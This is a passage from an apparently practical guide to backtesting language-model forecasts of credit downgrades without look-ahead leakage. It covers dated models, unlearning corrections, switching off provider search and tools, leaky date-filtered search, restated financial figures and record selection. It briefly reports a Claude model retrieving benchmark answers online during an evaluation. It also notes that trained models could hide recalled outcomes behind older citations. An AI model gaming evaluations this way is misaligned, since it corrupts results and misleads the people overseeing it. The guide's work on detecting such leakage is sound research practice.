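For DatedGPT, the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return by its variability, rose from 3.20 to 3.65.

The premium in the last column measures how strongly returns follow the part of the latest model's signal that the dated signal lacks, not the amount of inflation. The overall gain was much smaller, at 4.7 basis points for DatedGPT and 3.1 for PIT. Some of that gain may not be leakage, since the 2024 DatedGPT model also averaged slightly higher than the 2013 model on general benchmarks (41.8 against 39.4).

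These models are far less capable than the one the lender wants to use. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2024 model scored 23.7%, about the same as guessing. The DatedGPT models were also trained on text of at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words. An earnings call usually runs to several thousand words, so the lender would have to send extracts.

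A much larger dated model is unlikely to appear soon. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) points out that training one just for backtests would probably cost too much. Old text may also be too scarce, because current models need trillions of tokens and developers collected much of that text recently. DatedGPT's developers don't present their models as replacements for the leading ones. The lender can best use these models as an outside reference for how much later knowledge helps on a similar task.

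### Methods that weaken recall

Other researchers have tried to reduce the influence of later knowledge in models that already have it. Merchant and Levy do this while the model is writing. Before it produces each token, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. They train two small models, one on text to forget and one on text to retain, and use the difference to correct the large model:

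adjusted logits = large model + α × (retain model − forget model)

α sets the strength of the correction. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so with α = 1 the correction multiplies the large model's probability for each option by the retain model's and divides it by the forget model's. Suppose the large model gives "downgraded" a probability of 0.6 and "affirmed" 0.4, the forget model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the retain model gives 0.3 and 0.7. The two options then get weights of 0.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.225 and 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.4. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "downgraded" is about 0.14.

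Merchant and Levy tested this method on Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. When they made the model forget half of the company takeovers it had memorised, it named those deals significantly less often, and its score on a general benchmark barely fell. In another test, they reduced the effect of two airlines' old reputations on the model's choice of stocks. The text to forget came from 2014 to 2016 and the text to retain from 2022 to 2024, the reverse of what a backtest needs. Neither test required the model to forget everything after a date. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models predict a ticker symbol where the large one is about to write a company name, the correction may be mostly noise.

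FinCAD, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no extra models. It runs the same model twice, once with the payload and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers about the firm and date:

adjusted logits = (1 + α) × with payload − α × memory prompt

Here α varies by firm and date. Li and colleagues correct little when the model is equally confident about a share at every date, since they attribute this to its general assessment of the company. They correct more when its confidence is unusually high for one date, which they attribute to memorization.

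For Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models most affected, the correction cut backtest returns for 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45.4% on five large stocks. On 2025 data, after the cutoff, it left three of the five results unchanged. Across eleven models, the correction raised the rank correlation between performance in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and includes only one later year.

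Lower returns alone do not prove that FinCAD removed memory, because a correction that damages the model's reasoning would lower them too. One of the five models in the main tests lost 21.3 percentage points on a set of arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some memory may remain and that they have no true value to check the correction against.

Both methods need the logits for every possible next token, so the lender cannot apply them to a hosted model that returns only text. Li and colleagues suggest that an interface that returns the probabilities of a few answer tokens might allow a rough version, but they did not test this.

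*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) changes the model's weights instead. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a group of answers to each question and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Every answer must list its evidence with dates. Accuracy counts toward the reward only if no answer in the group cites anything from after the as-of date. Otherwise, each answer's reward depends only on how many claims it contains from after that date: 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two.

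Two open-weight Qwen models were trained to rank stocks, estimate athletes' salaries and predict court rulings. Before training, 2.1% to 12.7% of the models' claims relied on later information, even when the models were instructed to respect the date. After training, the range was 0.6% to 3.7%. But this measure counts only what the models write. Training also rewarded accuracy on past cases, and a model could get that reward by recalling the result and citing older evidence for it.

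In the stock tests, where 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance, the trained models scored about 0.63 on cases from December 2019 to June 2020. The untrained ones scored 0.48 and 0.50 on cases from after February 2026, which they could not remember. Zhang and Stadie interpret the difference as genuine prediction, but it would also appear if the trained models remembered outcomes without writing them down. The lender would need access to the weights to use this method.

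Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, try to stop a model from learning about particular firms and people. They train models of up to 3 billion parameters on text in which names are replaced with placeholders such as PERSON184. Although their software missed 10% to 13% of the names, the models' answers to factual questions without supporting text were close to random. With supporting text, the models did better than matching models trained on the original text. In one comparison, their accuracy on questions about supplied passages was 53.8%, against 47.7% for the matching model.

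Cohen and colleagues tested question answering and fact checking, not forecasting. They left numbers and dates in the text, so a model trained this way could still learn that unemployment jumped in April 2020. It would have trouble connecting a downgrade with a particular airline, but it could still raise its forecasts for airlines in general. Because the method starts with pretraining, only a model's developer can apply it.

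## Shutting off search, tools and hidden context

A web search while the model is making a prediction can supply information about a downgrade even if the training data contain none. The lender's test uses only the transcript as evidence, so the lender can switch off every outside source. Confirming that they are off is harder because most run on the provider's servers.

### What else can reach the model

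Besides the payload, text can reach a hosted model in at least five ways:

- Provider-run search. The model writes a query, the provider's servers run it, and the results join the text that the model reads before it answers.
- Code execution. Some models can write and run programs while answering. If the machine that runs them has network access, a program can download a web page.
- File stores. Some models can search documents that the user uploaded earlier. If a colleague put a spreadsheet of downgrades in the same store, the model can retrieve it.
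- Memory of earlier chats. Some chat applications carry notes from one conversation into the next. If an analyst discussed an airline's downgrade last month, it may turn up in today's forecast.
- System prompts. Providers can put recent facts in these, as Paleka and colleagues note of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application.

A chat application is poorly suited to backtesting because the provider chooses the system prompt and may turn on search or memory automatically. Calling the model directly through its programming interface (API) gives the tester more control, since each request lists the instructions, messages and tools.

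Some APIs come with search built in. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, search is on by default in Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. In the ordinary Messages API, the model can search only if the request lists the tool. OpenAI's Responses API works the same way, but its older Chat Completions API includes a model, gpt-5-search-api, that always searches the web before it answers.

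Services that pass requests on to several providers can also add browsing. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing forecasts on past events, uses software that checks each request before sending it and rejects any that contain extra tools, provider plug-ins or a browsing version of the model.

Search results from earlier in a conversation can also re-enter the model's context. Anthropic's API returns results with encrypted text that the user must send back to continue the conversation, and the API then restores the results. The lender should therefore start a new conversation for every record.

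### Turning the tools off

Telling the model not to search is not enough, because when search is available, the model decides from the prompt whether to use it. Anthropic says the things Claude searches for include information about specific organizations that might have changed, and a firm's credit rating fits that description.

The lender should leave search, code execution and file tools out of the request. An administrator can also disable web search for the whole organisation in Anthropic's console. Any Messages API request that includes the search tool then returns an error, so a later code change cannot restore search unnoticed.

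Setting `external_web_access` to false in OpenAI's search tool stops it from fetching live pages, but the tool still returns cached or indexed ones. The setting doesn't filter pages by the as-of date, so they may have been published years after it. The setting has no effect in older preview versions of the tool.

Both providers record tool use in the response:

| | Anthropic, Messages API | OpenAI, Responses API |
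|---|---|---|
| Sign of a search | A `server_tool_use` block named `web_search` | A `web_search_call` item |
| Number of searches | `web_search_requests`, under `usage.server_tool_use` | Count the search actions in those items |
| Pages retrieved | `web_search_tool_result` blocks | `sources`, if the request asks for it |

Anthropic's *Server tools* page adds that the ID of each such block starts with `srvtoolu_`, which distinguishes tools that Anthropic runs from those that the user's own software runs. OpenAI also returns code output and file search results, but only if the request lists them under `include`.

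These records can have gaps. The `response_inclusion` option in Anthropic's newest search tool can remove search blocks from the response when the model has processed the results with code, so the lender should leave it at the default, "full". OpenAI's search items sometimes omit the query. OpenAI's full list of sources also includes live data feeds, one of which is labeled `oai-finance`.

The model may search for some firms and not others, so a script should check every response in the backtest. If the script finds a tool call, the lender should correct the set-up and rerun the whole test. Dropping only the affected records could bias the sample, because the model may have searched for the firms whose outcomes were hardest to predict.

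### A test with today's news

The lender can test the closed set-up by asking for something published the same day:

1. Choose a fact that the model cannot guess, such as today's closing value of a share index to two decimal places.
2. Ask for it with the exact settings of the backtest, then ask again with search switched on.
3. Each time, check the answer, the usage record in the response and the lender's own network log.

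With search on, the answer should be correct and the record should show a search. If the record doesn't show one, the lender is checking the wrong field. With search off, the model should decline to answer or get the figure wrong, and the record should show no tool calls. A correct answer with an empty record would suggest that the model used a source the provider does not report.

The network log records connections from the lender's computers, so it would show a software library fetching web pages for the model. It cannot show a search run by the provider, because the lender's computers contact only the provider whether or not it runs a search.

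A wrong answer to a single question is weak evidence against occasional hidden retrieval. Suppose retrieval happened in 5% of calls and always produced the right figure. The probability that sixty questions would all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so sixty wrong answers make a rate of 5% or more unlikely. The lender should append some of these questions to real transcripts, in case the length or subject of the payload affects what the provider's system does.

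Nobody outside the provider can verify what happens on its servers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect hidden caches or retrieval software between the request and the model, and that a stronger claim would need evidence from the provider. The lender also cannot see whether the provider adds its own instructions to an API request. It can ask the provider for a written statement, but should report it as the provider's unverified claim.

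Developers can fail to cut their own models off from outside information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration connected models to the internet during security tests.

### Why a date filter is not enough

If the lender wants the model to look up news about each borrower, a backtest without search would measure a different system. The obvious solution is to set the search engine's date filter to the as-of date.

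In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They used 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with resolution dates from 2021 to 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages through Google's `before:` filter, using the day the question opened as the cutoff. They did the same with DuckDuckGo's date-range filter, which gave usable results for 389 questions. A model then scored each page from 0 (no relevant information from after the cutoff) to 4 (reveals the answer), with 3 meaning a major clue.

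| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The share of questions counted as leaky depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because one page in a hundred is enough. If the judge wrongly gave a 3 or 4 to 1% of pages at random, about 63% of questions would have such a page by chance. On 134 pages that people also scored, its scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

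A forecasting experiment gives better evidence that the leaks are real. It covered 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the training cutoff of the forecasting model, gpt-oss-120b. Each question had at least one page with a score of 4 in the Google results. The model forecast each question several times with different sets of pages:

| Pages supplied | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
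|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Fewer than five pages containing later information cut the mean score by more than half, while pages without it made almost no difference. Adding pages rated 3 to those rated 4 helped further, which El Lahib and colleagues attribute to corroboration.

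In the experiment that produced the drop from 0.242 to 0.108, every question had a page with the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without the clean ones a real search would also return. The drop is therefore not an estimate of inflation in an ordinary backtest. If 41% of questions gained this much and the rest gained nothing, the average improvement would be about 0.055, still more than five times the advantage of the skilled model in the earlier example with 200 clean records.

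El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although it listed launches up to 2023.
- Newer material surrounds an old article. The main text of a 2016 article contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. That answered the question.
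- A missing event can reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran covered 1951 to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024. A full list of the downgrades in 2020 would tell the lender's model the same about every firm not on it.
- Pages give the wrong date. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A script that checks a page's own date would let it through.

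Older cutoffs had more leakage. Among Google's results, 46.3% of pages for 2021 cutoffs contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 26.6% for 2025. The lender's calls from 2019 would probably be at least as badly affected as the 2021 questions.

Date-filtered searches can reveal a question's outcome even when they are run only a few weeks after the filter date. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results for prediction-market questions that were open in September 2026. After the markets had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with a filter for the original date. A judge flagged the filtered results as all but stating the outcome for 43% of questions with Serper, which returns Google's results, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. These percentages are somewhat too high, because the judge also flagged 10% of questions in the originally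 saved results, mostly because the information was already public or the judge was mistaken.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 when it forecast from the saved Tavily results. With the filtered results, it scored 0.137 using Tavily and 0.080 using Exa. The market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so beating them by this much should have aroused suspicion. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar check on 150 settled questions. A model beat the market price by 0.052 with only a publication-date filter, but matched it with results from a snapshot service that enforced the cutoff. The lender could make the same comparison with forecasts implied by the firms' bond prices on the day of each call.

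### Frozen archives

Later edits cannot affect pages saved before the as-of date. Bench to the Future (2025), from FutureSearch, uses pages that its developers collected while each question was still open. The search ranking can still leak later information. El Lahib and colleagues explain that the system orders its results with a live Google search and then removes pages that are not in the archive. For example, an obscure 2019 article about an airline's debts may rank first today because the airline later failed.

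Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this by ranking pages using only the archive's contents. Their archive holds about 20.1 million news pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article before the as-of date. Common Crawl has collected news since 2016, so the lender could build a similar archive for October 2019.

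The Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites, is less convenient for this. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), it limits the rate of requests, and a model that follows a link to an unsaved page gets an error.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive built from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, dating from January 2024 to January 2026. Whichever tool the model uses, the database checks each document's creation time against the cutoff before returning it, so the model cannot get around the cutoff by rewording a query.

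Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 216 prediction markets, setting the cutoff one day before each market closed. Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight models, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. Search can therefore help even without pages from after the cutoff. The test probably overstates how much it would help on an ordinary sample, because they used the known outcomes to measure how well the archive covered each market and kept only those with strong coverage. They also note that Reddit covers sports and trading far better than corporate events, so the lender would find little there about most of its borrowers.

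The lender can also start archiving search results now for later use. Tao and colleagues record what four search services return every two days while a question is open, so they can test different models on the same evidence. Switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models they compared differed by only 0.027, so the lender should save results from the service it intends to use.

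### Filtering live results

In OracleProto, the model searches the live web but controls only the wording of each query. The software adds the date limit. A second model then reads every result and removes any that mention something from after the cutoff date, or where the timing is unclear. It sees the result and the cutoff date, but not the question or the answer.

The last restriction matters because a filter given the answer could remove a legitimate early forecast just because it proved right. Wang and colleagues describe this happening in another system, whose filter withheld an award prediction published two days before the announcement.

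To measure how many leaks the filter missed, Ma and colleagues had a model check 10,000 results that the filter had kept. The model found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had passed. Up to about 0.3% of the passed results could still contain a leak, so the true rate might be as high as about 1.7%.

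That rate applies to individual search results, and each forecast draws on several. For one of the models, GLM-5, the filter left about 7.6 results per forecast. If leaks were independent, about 10% of its forecasts would include at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0137)^7.6 ≈ 0.10

Leaks probably cluster in particular questions, which would lower the share of forecasts affected. The lender should report that share as well as the share of results affected.

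The filter had a large effect on scores in a test of four models on 300 questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the models scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 with filtered search, and 72 to 73 with only the date limit. Removing the filter raised every model's score by at least 12.65 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main benchmark.

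Some of that increase may be legitimate. The filter discarded 57% to 60% of the results, including schedules and forecasts that a person could have read at the time. It also made mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 as later than a cutoff in April 2026.

No filter can correct a wrong outcome date. OracleProto's records gave 8 June 2026 as the date for a question about the Monaco Grand Prix, so searches could return pages dated up to 7 June. A report published on 7 June named the top three drivers. One model found that report and answered correctly in all three attempts. The lender should use the date when the agency announced each downgrade, which may be earlier than the date in its data supplier's records.

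### When the test itself is online

A search can also lead a model to the test questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three types of contamination:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search returns links to sites that host the test or similar exam questions.
- In question-context leakage, a retrieved page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, without the answer.
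- In explicit answer leakage, a page contains both the question and its answer.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, it retrieved explicit answers for 507 of 2,089 questions, or about 24%. When an answer appeared during a search, the share of correct predictions rose from 19% to 79% by the next step. Links to the test had no consistent effect by themselves. Accuracy on questions with such links was higher on four of the sets and lower on the other two.

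Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%, but this figure is uncertain. It matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and on the 77 questions without contamination (20.8%). The two groups may differ in difficulty, and with so few questions, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most two percentage points.

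They also tested commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. Its accuracy was already 97% without search, so the leaks could add at most 3 points, and with search it was 99%. Valyu Deep Research found no leaked answers, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But on questions written from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

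Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 obtained benchmark answers online during an evaluation. If the lender allows search, it should keep its list of firms and outcomes off the internet and check the retrieved URLs for sites that host datasets.

Even when every document in an archive is correctly dated, a model can use what it remembers to decide what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models without tools on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and the best model still answered 44.5% of the questions within four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. A model that remembers an airline's downgrade may therefore search for signs of trouble and cite only genuine articles from 2019. Every article would pass the date check, although the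 model would not have looked for them without knowing the outcome.

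## Restricting the payload to what was known at the time

Even when the model cannot search, the lender may send it the outcome by mistake. Such mistakes, known as leakage, are older than language models. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues note in *Leakage in data mining* that leakage has been called "one of the top ten data mining mistakes".

Suppose the lender supplements each transcript with data from its own systems, such as the firm's debt, its credit rating and an analyst's notes. It exports these in December 2026 for calls held in 2019. Unless its systems kept the old values, the export contains the values as of December 2026.

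The lender should list the permitted fields and have a script build each payload from those fields alone. A list of forbidden fields is weaker, because a colleague can add a column that nobody thought to forbid. The lender should also record where each permitted field's value comes from and when it became available.

### Fields written after the event

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each admission, mainly for billing, and finalise them only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these codes alone to predict which patients would die in hospital. The data covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, and the best model had an AUROC of 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

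The codes most strongly associated with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care". Doctors usually don't have these codes when a patient arrives. Other codes leaked information about the outcome less obviously. In one model, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor conditions when a patient is otherwise stable.

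The documentation of this dataset warns against using the codes to predict events in the same admission. Of the 92 studies that made such predictions from this dataset or its predecessor, 37 still used the codes. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun those studies, so nobody knows how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes are harmless, because doctors usually know about a chronic condition such as diabetes from earlier visits.

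The lender's database might have a similar field, such as the name of the officer recovering a bad loan. Staff fill it in only when a borrower is in trouble, so whether it is filled in helps predict a downgrade. The lender has to remove the whole field from every payload, because deleting only the names would still show which borrowers had one.

The date attached to a value may not be the date when somebody wrote it. US hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add the mark after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the storage time, when the value entered the records system. They also want each study to state the source and timing of every class of variable. For a call on 24 October 2019, the lender's statement might begin like this:

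| Field | Risk in a 2026 export | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Net debt | The company restated it later | The latest figure published before the call |
| Credit rating | The field shows today's rating | The rating on the morning of the call |
| Industry code | Staff changed it after a takeover | The code in a backup from that month, or nothing |
| Recovery officer | Staff fill it in only for troubled loans | Nothing |
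| Analyst's notes | The file contains later entries | Entries that the change log dates before the call |

If nobody can establish when staff wrote a value, the lender should leave it out.

Published research contains many errors of this kind. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals cover every type of leakage, including failures to separate training data from test data, so they do not measure how often the input fields caused the leakage.

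Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers on predicting civil war. They found errors only in the four that had claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth. One paper had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs, and the other three had filled in missing values incorrectly. The lender could make a similar mistake by replacing a missing debt figure from 2019 with the firm's average over 2015 to 2025. It should leave the gap, or fill it only from figures that were public before the call.

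### First-published and revised figures

Companies often change figures they have already published, and many databases keep only the latest version. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron as an example. They write that it changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, but Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001) shows that it announced the restatement on 8 November 2001 and that it went back to 1997. The figures below are in millions of dollars:

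| Year | Net income, as reported | Net income, restated | Debt, as reported | Debt, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 9 | 6,254 | 6,965 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 | 7,357 | 7,918 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 | 8,152 | 8,837 |
| 2000 | 979 | 847 | 10,229 | 10,857 |

Suppose a tester wants a forecast for Enron as of April 2001 and takes the 2000 figures from a database that keeps only the latest, restated values. The payload then contains lower profit and higher debt than any outside analyst could have seen at the time. If it also includes a transcript in which executives give the original profit, the mismatch suggests a later restatement, which is a strong hint of trouble at a company that went bankrupt that December.

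The tester has to send the original figures, even though they were wrong and the restated ones describe the company better, because the test is supposed to show how the model would have done with the information people had at the time. When the lender uses the model on this quarter's calls, some of the new figures may be wrong too.

Breitschwerdt (2015), in *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals*, separates two questions about any past figure: when it became known, and what the figure was at that time. His example is the German company Siemens, whose 2012 financial year ended on 30 September. It published three values for that year's operating income:

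- €7,044 million in a press release on 8 November 2012
- €6,929 million in the audited accounts on 28 November 2012
- €6,372 million in the following year's accounts on 27 November 2013

Researchers who have only the latest values often add a delay, for example by treating annual results as known 45 days after the year ends. This roughly answers the first question but not the second. For 15 November 2012, a database that keeps only the latest values would have given €6,929 million if queried in September 2013. Queried in September 2014, it would give €6,372 million, a figure Siemens did not publish until a year after the test date. The test's inputs would therefore depend on when the researcher ran it.

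Among more than 5,500 companies in developed markets, 78% restated their annual revenue at least once within 400 days. Many restatements are small or follow from mergers and changes in accounting rules, so most would reveal little about a downgrade. Breitschwerdt also worked for S&P Capital IQ, which sells databases that preserve the original figures. In his own tests on the 1,000 largest US companies, using the latest figures with a delay changed the average monthly return by less than 0.05 percentage points in 20 of 24 comparisons. For smaller US companies, the differences were larger, reaching up to 0.15 points.

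The lender can buy data with the original values or copy the figures from the company's filings. It should also check the filing date, because large US companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their accounts. The full accounts for a quarter ending on 30 September may not appear until 9 November, so executives could discuss the results on a call in October before investors had seen all of the figures.

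### Later text, file names and row order

Free text is harder to date than a number. A transcript supplier may put the company's current name at the top of an old transcript, or add a note that another firm has since bought the company. An analyst may have added a sentence to a 2019 memo in 2021.

The lender should look for the earliest saved copy of each document and compare that copy with the version it plans to send. It can also search the text for any year later than the as-of date and for phrases such as "formerly", "since acquired" and "as it turned out". This search will miss additions without such clues, so a model or a person should also read the text.

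*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a forecasting question and its answer. The model checks the title, background and rules for settling the question one by one for anything that states or hints at the answer, and rewrites only the parts that leak it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing forecasting agents, applies a similar check to news articles, flagging any dated less than two days before a market closes and any earlier one that already reports the result.

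A checker that is given the answer finds more leaks, but it may also flag a remark from 2019 that merely turned out to be right. The lender should use it only to mark passages for review. A person should then remove any passage written after the call, but keep an executive's warning about debt even if a downgrade followed.

Identifiers can also carry information about the outcome. Perlich, Melville and colleagues won a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer from medical data. They found that the patient identifier helped to predict the diagnosis, and *Breast Cancer Identification* lists this among the most important parts of their solution. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains that such an identifier may reflect a patient's region or demographic group rather than the disease. If most patients with cancer came from one clinic and that clinic's patients had low identifiers, a low identifier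 would predict cancer.

The lender might keep its transcripts in folders named "performing" and "workout", or export a table with all the downgraded firms first. It should give each record a new random number, shuffle the order and send no file names, folder names or internal references. It also has to decide whether to send the company's name and the date, which are legitimate information but can lead the model to use what it memorized in training.

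### Separate calls and stored payloads

The lender should put only one record in each payload, in addition to starting a new conversation for every record. If a payload contains a firm's calls from October 2019 and October 2020, the second transcript may mention the downgrade that the model has to predict from the first. A competitor's later transcript could mention it too. Paleka and colleagues point out a similar problem in training, where a question about who will win an election gives information about who won the primaries.

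Any solved examples in the instructions also need to be limited to what was known at the forecast date. For a forecast as of October 2019, an example showing that an agency downgraded an airline in May 2020 reveals later information. The wording of the instructions can also reveal later events, for instance by describing the task as a study of borrowers during the pandemic.

The lender should save the model ID, the settings and the exact payload, with all text and data filled in. A template and a link to the database are not enough, because the database may return different data later.

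It should then compute a hash of each saved file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. Before running the test, the lender can deposit the hashes with an auditor or another third party that records the date. A reviewer who later receives the files can recompute the hashes and compare them with the deposited ones.

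Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the files since the deposit, but not that the files were free of leakage or that the lender sent those files to the provider. The reviewer could check what was sent by resending a sample and comparing the responses, but this would be only weak evidence because a model's answers often vary between runs.

### Leakage through the choice of records

Even a payload with only old information can reveal the outcome through logical leakage, as with the calls from early 2026 that already had a result. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 could look up the answer. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, when she would have turned 100, so including the question in a 2025 backtest implied that the answer was "no". A model could work this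 out if it knew or guessed when the test was taking place.

The question no longer has this flaw. Since April 2026, a tester could have confirmed either answer.

Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in two datasets. One contained questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Because that question settled years before its deadline, the answer had to be "yes".

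The affected questions, at least 3.8% of this dataset and 10% of the other, can matter when models have similar scores. A forecast of 0.5 on such a question adds 0.25 to the total Brier score. If a model that would otherwise forecast 0.5 works out the answers, its average score falls by up to 0.038 × 0.25 = 0.0095 in the first dataset and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 in the second. The four models compared in ForecastGym differed by only 0.027. Paleka and colleagues have not shown that any model used this shortcut, so these reductions are upper estimates for the shares they found.

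Their remedy requires every possible outcome to be checkable at the time of the test, so the lender should choose records by the date of the call. If it runs the test in mid-December 2026 with a twelve-month outcome, it can use only calls made up to mid-December 2025. It should also decide in advance what to do if an agency withdraws a rating during the twelve months.

Leaving out difficult cases can make a model seem more accurate than it is. This probably happened in a study of autism diagnosis, described by Kapoor and Narayanan, that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The lender would have the same problem if it dropped firms that an agency had put on review but not downgraded.

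The wording of a question written from a news report can give away the answer. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would not have expected this, but someone wrote the question because it had happened.

To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions from several datasets. It received no news articles and was too old to have learned the outcomes it had to predict. For the dataset with the Detroit example, their main text reports accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, but their appendix instead gives up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Either result is far above chance. Accuracy was 55% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting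 site, against 50% for guessing.

Some of this accuracy could come from legitimate patterns, such as certain types of event being rare. But general patterns can hardly explain the difference between the datasets, so how the questions were written probably matters a lot.

### A small model as a check

The lender can run a similar test on its own payloads by training a small conventional model, such as a logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict downgrades from the payload fields, first one at a time and then together. This model has no pretraining, so if it predicts too well, the cause is the fields or the choice of records rather than anything a language model learned in pretraining.

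The test should include the record's position in the file, the length of the transcript, the number of blanks and the document's last-modified date, even though people don't usually think of these as fields. For the text, the lender can count how often each word appears and see which words the small model relies on most.

The small model should train on some firms and test on others, because it may otherwise recognise a firm that appears in both groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists implausibly high performance from one or a few features as a sign that the inputs contain the outcome. It also warns that a high score is a reason to investigate but does not settle whether the data are clean.

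With 100 downgrades among 1,000 independent records, a useless field has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03. A value of 0.55 is therefore only weak evidence that a field is predictive. If the lender tests forty useless fields, about two will fall outside 0.44 to 0.56 by chance. A value of 0.9 from one field needs an explanation, and so does a moderate value from a field that should be irrelevant, like the corneal injury in the hospital data.

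Some fields predict well for good reasons, as a firm's debt on the day of the call should. An industry code may also predict well because of how the lender split the data. If the small model trains on some airlines from 2020 and is tested on others, it has learned from outcomes that nobody knew in 2019, though the code itself may be legitimate. Before removing a strong field, the lender should trace a few of its values back to the original document or change log to find out when someone entered them.

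The check can miss rare leaks. If three transcripts out of 1,000 mention the later downgrade in a header, the small model has too few examples to learn the pattern, but a language model can read the header. The lender therefore still has to search the text, and should read in full the payloads of the records where the language model's correct forecasts were most surprising.

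## Masking names and dates

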